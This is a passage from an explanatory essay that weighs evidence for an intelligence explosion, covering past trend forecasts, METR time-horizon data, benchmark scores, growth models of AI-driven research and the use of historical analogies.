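Here *N* is the population in year *t*. The best fit gave *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.99 and *t*₀ = 2026.87. As *t* approaches *t*₀, the divisor shrinks towards zero, so the fitted population goes to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Because *k* is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before *t*₀ halves. The curve differed from the 24 estimates by about 7% on average, and the three put the uncertainty in the date at 5.5 years either way.

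On that Friday about 8.3 billion people were alive. The formula already gave 96 billion for the start of 2025. *End of the world in 2026?* plots later figures against the 1960 curve and shows them diverging from it around 2000. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". He was right about the level, since the curve gave 4.7 billion for that year and the world had about 5 billion. But the curve also implied growth of 2.5% a year by then, and the actual rate was below 2%.

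The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the break in the trend to the decade after the forecast, when population growth began to slow. In his account, growth had come from a loop in which more people produced more technology and more technology supported more people. That loop failed when technology no longer led to more people, decades before total population departed from the forecast curve.

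The margin of 5.5 years measured how tightly the old estimates fixed the date if the curve was right, and made no allowance for the curve being wrong. Von Foerster and colleagues did notice that the curve failed when extended backwards. It put the first human 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then thought the universe was 24 billion years old. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. They also forecast only what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two millennia, and Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect it to become infinite. The paper proposed cutting the birth rate to about half.

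### Computing power

Vinge's 1993 essay also extrapolates from a trend. Vinge expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast assumed that enough hardware leads to intelligence. He conceded the weakness of this assumption in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, where he suggested that a singularity might not occur because people never work out how to write the software.

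In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted how much computation a fixed sum of money could buy, from the punched-card machines of 1900 to modern chips, and dated the singularity to 2045. He answered the objection that all growth flattens by arguing that each technology follows an S-curve, but when one runs out another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the sum of the curves keeps rising. This describes the twentieth century well, but it assumes that there will always be a next technology. The physicist Theodore Modis, who also forecasts with S-curves, replied that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of such a curve for endless growth.

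Another of Kurzweil's charts plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the time before the present on one axis and the gap to the next milestone on the other. On logarithmic scales the points fall near a straight line, which suggests that events are speeding up towards our own time. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that the choice of milestones produces the line. For example, if a historian lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the points fall exactly on a straight line. A historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500.

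Muehlhauser's book had stated flatly that machines would surpass humans this century, but by 2016 he was far more cautious. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risk, he gave very little weight to forecasts that estimate how much computation a human brain performs and then extend hardware trends until a machine of that power is affordable. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and if the price of computing halves every two years, a disagreement by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about 20 years. The forecasts he listed therefore ranged from about 2019 to 2087, and one method implied that hardware equal to a brain could already be rented for about $3 an hour.

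If that estimate was right, hardware alone had not been enough. Most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Someone pointed out to him that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home in the wild. Forecasts based on hardware have done better since then. Researchers found learning methods that turn more computing power into more ability, and the resulting systems are why forecasters now have a trend in ability that they can extend.

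Muehlhauser also cites Carie Mullins's (2012) review of past technology forecasts, which suggested that extending quantitative trends usually works better than asking experts. This is a good reason to prefer trends to expert opinion, though most technology forecasts concern devices much like those already on sale.

### Decades without human-level AI

The forecasters also had to explain why human-level AI had not arrived. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, compare the situation to a coin of unknown weight. Somebody tosses it once a year, and human-level AI arrives the first time it lands heads. Researchers founded the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2012 the coin had come up tails 56 times in a row. The probability of that run depends on the coin:

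- with a 90% chance of heads each year, 0.1⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁵⁶
- with a 10% chance, 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%
- with a 1% chance, 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%

Fifty-six tails all but rule out the coin with a 90% chance of heads and are strong evidence against the 10% coin, but they are only weak evidence against the 1% coin. If somebody in 1956 had thought the 1% coin and a coin that never lands heads equally probable, the probability of the 1% coin would have fallen only from 50% to 36%. The 1% coin also still has about a 40% chance of landing heads at least once in the next fifty tosses.

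Each year, the model uses only one observation, whether the forecast event has happened. Two forecasters would get the same answer from it even if one had seen computers improve at every task and the other had seen no improvement. It also gives the event the same chance in 1960 as in 2010, although anyone who thinks the chance depends on computing power would have expected it not to happen in 1960. Both faults are reasons to look at what AI systems can do before the event happens.

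### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produces the trend that people cite most in 2026. Its researchers take software tasks, measure or estimate how long each takes a skilled person, and record how often a model completes them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. A technical note by METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

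horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, the bracketed term equals 1/4, so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The original study, from March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, is already hard to measure with this method.

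| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |

The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR needs tasks that a model fails to measure the limit of its ability. METR responded with longer, more open-ended tasks in its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

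The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then raised it by 55% after enlarging the test, though the model had not changed. Human testers had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged test, and METR estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10%. It could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

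The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 was within this easier range. Growth has not slowed beyond that range, which makes the recent part of the trend more impressive.

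### From the test to the work

Most criticism of METR's chart is about what the tasks leave out. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer must be able to score every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. When the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 16 hours in spring 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the alarm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that a model that fails half the time is not reliable, and that the chart covers only software. Second Thoughts had already complained in 2025, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, that readers had taken METR's study to confirm that AI would replace most workers within five years.

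METR's update tests part of this objection by including tasks that require judgment, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a task if a computer can check each result. They cannot easily do this for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

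AI companies' records of their own work provide a harder test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's formula through the two points in each month, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes. It doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's rate, but the October horizon is less than a tenth of a working week. On the same rough fit, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 17.

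In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure from the companies' fuller data. In November 2026 he put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 to 41 times as high. Part of the gap comes from how the horizon is defined, since METR times a generally skilled programmer and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Calling the charts "wrong" is too strong for the 50% horizon, which grows quickly in both places, but it is a good criticism of reading "a week" on METR's chart as a week of a researcher's job.

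### Scores that run out

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly a trend can begin and end. The tests are puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge and that a model cannot solve by recalling its training data. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

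The third version puts the solver in small interactive worlds with unstated rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation published it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Such jumps refute the expectation that models would stay helpless at unfamiliar puzzles. In March, forecasters had no trend on ARC-AGI-3 to extend, and a forecast that scores would stay at 1% would have been badly wrong by autumn. The scores cannot be extended upwards either, because a percentage stops at 100. Every such test therefore traces an S-curve, however the underlying ability changes. Once models have finished a test, it can show that they passed a level people reach, but not how far past it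 they are. METR tried to avoid this limit by measuring in hours, which have no ceiling, but it still runs out of tasks.

### How dated forecasts have fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The scenario relied partly on METR's trend and assumed that the doubling time would shrink. It made enough dated predictions for readers to check it against events.

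The first checks went against the scenario. In August 2025, in a Less Wrong thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, commenters observed that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's accelerating line reached 4 hours by the end of the year. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, was 75%, while the scenario's figure for the end of that month was 85%. One commenter called GPT-5's horizon strong evidence against accelerating growth. He was right that no model would reach 4 hours in 2025. But according to the chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos reached it in early 2026, only months after the scenario's date.

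By November 2026, two careful readers of the evidence had reached opposite verdicts on the original scenario. Naam found that it overestimated the length of real research tasks by more than 100 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cited METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and judged this to be several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion.) A forecast can be far too high by Naam's measure and slightly too low by METR's, because Naam measured the tasks that agents finish reliably on their own, while METR estimated how fast scores rise at a company where people use those agents all day.

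Forecasters have also underestimated progress. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that Cotra, a researcher at METR, withdrew her predictions for 2026 about a month after publishing them, because improvement in software agents had sped up and outpaced her cautious estimates.

Recent forecasts on the measured scale, made one or two years ahead, have missed by months. Older forecasts predicted a transformed world decades ahead. Those whose dates have passed, such as Good's and von Foerster's, failed outright. The dates for others, such as Vinge's and Kurzweil's, have not yet arrived.

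### How far the line reaches

The METR trend is good evidence that in late 2027 AI systems will complete longer checkable software tasks than they do now. The doubling time has held up under new tasks, new statistical methods and criticism of the estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and the companies' own data show the same kind of growth. Anyone who forecasts no further progress needs a reason to think the trend will stop immediately. At the present rate, task length would grow from a week of human work to a month in two doublings, or about seven months.

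The trend can be extrapolated further, but with less and less evidence to support it. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches tasks of a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028 and tasks of a forty-year career in early 2030. Nobody can time people on a forty-year programming task, so at that length the measure no longer has a meaning that anyone could check, much like von Foerster's first human. The growth also may not last that long, because it depends partly on companies' spending on computing, which cannot keep multiplying for ever.

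In steady exponential growth, every doubling takes as long as the last, so no year marks a break. The singularity hypothesis requires the doublings to shorten. If each took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many would fit into 36 months, and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date, as von Foerster's did. METR's doubling time fell from 196 days over the whole period to 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. The latest figure, 3.6 months or about 110 days, comes from a different set of tasks, so it does not prove that the acceleration has ended, but the sequence does not show a steady shortening either.

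Even a clear shortening could come from AI systems speeding up AI research, or from companies spending more on a new training method until that method is exhausted. These two causes would produce the same trend for a year or two and very different trends afterwards, so choosing between them requires a model of how the improvement happens.

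## Reasoning from how self-improvement would work

Strictly, only observations are evidence, but a tested theory of how one improvement leads to the next could indirectly confirm the prediction of an intelligence explosion, as chemistry does for predictions about the acid bath.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked for such a theory. He wanted researchers to work out the returns on cognitive reinvestment instead of comparing the explosion with earlier events. These returns are how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it already has to get better algorithms or more and faster computers.

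### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky introduces the question with a nuclear reactor. In 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. As with Häggström's *k* for self-improvement, the total number of neutrons is limited only if *k* is below 1. Each stray neutron then starts a chain of 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons on average, which is 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 100 at *k* = 0.99.

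Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. While his team added layer 57, they kept cadmium-covered rods in the pile to absorb neutrons. Then they drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and settled at a higher level. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

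Someone who had only the chart of neutron counts would have predicted that the count would level off again, as it had after every earlier step. Fermi could predict the first self-sustaining chain reaction because he had learned how neutrons and uranium behave from experiments on quantities far too small to sustain one.

He also needed to know *k* precisely, since it was only 1.0006 that afternoon. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, as fission products broke down, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. The reaction grew slowly because it depended on these late neutrons. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

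Yudkowsky said he intended no analogy between uranium and minds, and he conceded that nobody understood thinking the way Fermi understood the pile. Nobody had measured how much harder each improvement to an algorithm is to find than the last, or how much a better algorithm helps in finding another. He therefore hoped to learn only roughly whether *k* for self-improving AI lies well below 1, just above 1 or far above it, rather than to make a prediction as exact as Fermi's.

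### Three possible returns

If *k* is well below 1, self-improvement dies out. The argument for a low *k* is that on most problems in computer science, each further step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the last. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back the base-10 logarithm of that, 3 units. If it then puts in 1,003 units, it gets back 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this case, engineers can build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the machines cost more than they are worth and people keep doing most skilled work.

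Companies' use of AI has already contradicted the economic part of that scenario. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. Returns could still be logarithmic, because AI could take over the work of human researchers and then find little left to improve.

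If *k* is just above 1, self-improvement continues steadily, which Yudkowsky calls "intelligence combustion". The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without runaway growth. Any one AI would contribute only a small part of the total, so growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who expected an economy run by machines to double in somewhere between a month and a year.

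If *k* is far above 1, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to evolve. People have made all their inventions since then without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. But natural selection improved brains by blind trial, rather than by one brain designing a better one, so its pace is some evidence of how hard brains were to improve that way, and much weaker evidence of how hard AI is for AI to improve.

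None of the three arguments measures *k* for AI research. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write its position as a curve of returns, so that historical facts could rule out some curves. Economists have since done much of this for AI research.

### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers made the same question into one premise of a deductive argument, and called the premise the proportionality thesis. With it, the case for an explosion runs:

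1. People will build a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human.
2. A designer that is more intelligent by some proportion can design a system that is more intelligent by at least the same proportion.
3. Each machine will design its successor, and will do so quickly.
4. So after enough rounds, and before long, machines will be far more intelligent than any human.

The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on premise 2. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 rounds. If each round's percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never passes 2.7 times its starting level. After two rounds, intelligence is 1.21 times its starting level in the first case and 1.20 times in the second, so an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart.

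Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that Alan Turing was only a somewhat better designer than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections. First, the example is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many later rounds. Second, it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound. They remove this support for premise 2 but do not show that the premise is false.

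### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues against premise 2 by comparing research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the slow fish in the shallows first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. From 1971 to 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry kept Moore's law going only by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same decline, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

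He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

Thorstad also points to chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo ratings, the usual measure in chess, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A gain of 400 points always multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in odds. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it is also a problem for Chalmers. A machine that designs a successor "more intelligent by the same proportion"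 on one scale may not do so on another, and there is no agreed scale.

The figures on drugs, crops and chips are better evidence, and most people who model an explosion accept that ideas get harder to find. They reply that AI could increase the number of researchers faster than the difficulty rises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accounts for the rising difficulty and still finds that technology could advance about fiftyfold in the decade after AI matches human research effort, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary pace. Economists use a growth model to compare the growth in researchers with the rise in difficulty.

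### A growth model with AI as the researcher

The model needs one equation:

d*S*/d*t* = *R*^*a* × *S*^(1−*b*)

Here *S* is the level of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and *R* is research effort. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate, *R*^*a* / *S*^*b*. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, *S*^*b* keeps rising and growth slows, as in Thorstad's pond.

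Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*a*−*b*), and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b*−*a*) times as long as the last. The table shows three cases with *a* = 0.6, with time measured in units of the first doubling.

| *b* | *a*/*b* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
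|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | equally long | 3.0 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times as long | 3.3 | 16.7 |

In the top row, progress accelerates, and if nothing interfered, infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. In the bottom row, progress slows forever. Yet if the first doubling takes four and a half months, the third is complete after about 13 months in the top row and 15 in the bottom.

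Thorstad is therefore right that *b* is above zero, but an explosion is ruled out only if *b* is larger than *a*. Economists call the ratio *a*/*b* the returns to research and write it *r*. It can be estimated from records, because when software improves at a steady rate, each doubling of effort brings *r* doublings of *S*.

Thorstad's own figures for chips show that research productivity can fall steeply in a field whose returns are still far above 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings, so *r* was about 5. AI software may not do as well. Chip research used capital as well as labour, and Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower when only labour grows.

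### What the estimates show

Most of the recent work concerns a software explosion, in which progress accelerates even though the stock of computers and the number of human researchers stay fixed. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for several branches of AI from historical records. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adjusts such records for limited computing power and for AI that becomes smarter. The latest estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which also collects earlier ones, including a figure for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

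| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both acceleration and slowing. The exception is the range for language models, the most relevant field, but the data behind it are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Companies were also buying more computers throughout the period, so the figure may credit software with gains that came from hardware. Most estimates also leave out the improvements that companies make to a model after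 its main training, which causes errors in the other direction.

A commenter on Less Wrong complained that half the inputs to one of Davidson and Houlden's estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The warning applies to all of these figures, although a rough estimate with a stated range is still better than a bare "unquestionably".

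Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, work out what returns above 1 would mean. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as today. That speed depends on the oddly high value of *a*, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Tadepalli and Ord both assume that *a* is at most 1. If *r* stays the same but *a* is 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

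Tadepalli objects to the way the model counts researchers. If *R* is proportional to *S*, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of computers over more and more tasks.

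He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He then drew his six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

The capability figure is less certain than it seems. Tadepalli derives it from METR's 50% time horizon and argues that the choice of success rate does not matter, because METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown equally fast. On the rough fit to OpenAI's records of its own research, however, the 80% horizon grew at less than a quarter of the rate he uses, and using that slower rate in his formula lowers the capability return to about 0.8. Two data points a month are too few to settle the matter, but they show that the answer may depend on how reliable an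 AI researcher has to be.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI self-improvement already sustains itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their calibration, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The next doubling would arrive as quickly as the last if those points also doubled the productivity of AI research, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. From the speed-ups engineers report, they estimate a gain of around 9% per point since coding agents arrived, so 4.5 points would raise productivity by only about half. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point has been rising.

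These derivations are valid or nearly so, but uncertainty about their parameters carries over to their conclusions. In Tadepalli's simulation, the same algebra produces an explosion in none of the draws where efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range and in 85% of those where it is in the fastest fifth.

### Whether computing power is the limit

The simple growth model also assumes that ten times as many AI researchers provide ten times as much research effort. But researchers need computers for their experiments, and in a software explosion the stock of computers is fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can replace experiments.

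The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. Suppose that the two count equally at the start, and that AI labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it does not quite double, because the fixed supply of computing power limits what the added labour can contribute.

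Whitfill and Wu obtained opposite results from two models. In one, labour and computing power are substitutes, so an explosion remains possible. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and labour and computing power are strong complements, so computing power limits progress. Better algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion.

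The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments show what will work at full size. Researchers already use small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones, and better methods might extend this. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains with little, so a researcher limited to small experiments could have undervalued one of the field's most important ideas. Chan and colleagues accurately call the evidence mixed.

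Tadepalli's model covers only the computers that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training. Any real chance that the latter will run short lowers his 49% estimate for an explosion. The model also leaves out chips and investment, which could raise the chance if AI earned the money for more computers or designed better ones.

### How fast the loop can turn

A system must be complete before it can help build the next one, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. The growth model leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous.

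Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years, they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the time per doubling stops shrinking at the fourth. Speed then increases sixteenfold a year and never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he thinks is highly unlikely.

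This counts against a singularity in the mathematical sense, but much less against the singularity hypothesis, which does not require anything infinite. Ord himself notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way the loop could fall short. AI might become very good at research that a computer can check quickly, such as making models cheaper to run, without improving equally at other work. They also expect growth spurts. If AI improves only one of two steps that cost the same, the whole process becomes at most twice as efficient, however good that step gets. During the spurt, the figures would look like the start of an explosion.

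A company cannot tell from its current returns alone whether an explosion is under way. Ord shows that the outcome depends on the whole path, because returns can strengthen or weaken at later stages. A measured *r* above 1 is therefore limited evidence for an explosion, and an *r* below 1 is limited evidence against it. Small errors also matter a great deal when *r* is near 1, and measurements of AI progress are far less precise than Fermi's measurements of neutrons.

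### Which measurements would help

Tadepalli calculates that learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Outsiders have to infer the rate from sources such as the prices of openly available models, but the leading companies could get it from their own records.

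Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that companies could publish, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. They found no public data on the share that goes to AI researchers. A company could test for a computing bottleneck by randomly giving some teams extra labour and others extra computing power. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times.

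An informative test may already be under way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI labour substitutes well for people and experiments, and returns are above 1, the company's software efficiency should soon improve noticeably faster. If it keeps improving at the old pace, either returns are lower than advocates need or something other than labour is holding research back.

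## Analogies with past events

Growth models of self-improvement depend on quantities that nobody has measured precisely, so advocates and critics also argue from history. They compare an intelligence explosion with the evolution of the human brain, the industrial revolution or the spread of electricity. Some conclude that it would be fast, others that it would be slow or unlikely. Each comparison helps only if the past event resembles the predicted one in ways that affect its speed or likelihood.

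### When a resemblance counts as evidence

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so life is more likely to have existed on the earlier Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses this case to show that a shared feature may make the conclusion less likely.

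In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two conditions for such cases. The shared features must be causally connected with the result in the known case, and the new case must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once worked out how heat spreads by treating it like a flowing fluid. They then discovered that heat can turn into other forms of energy, so its total amount can change, unlike a fluid's. A constant total was central to the theory of flow, so the analogy failed Hesse's second condition.

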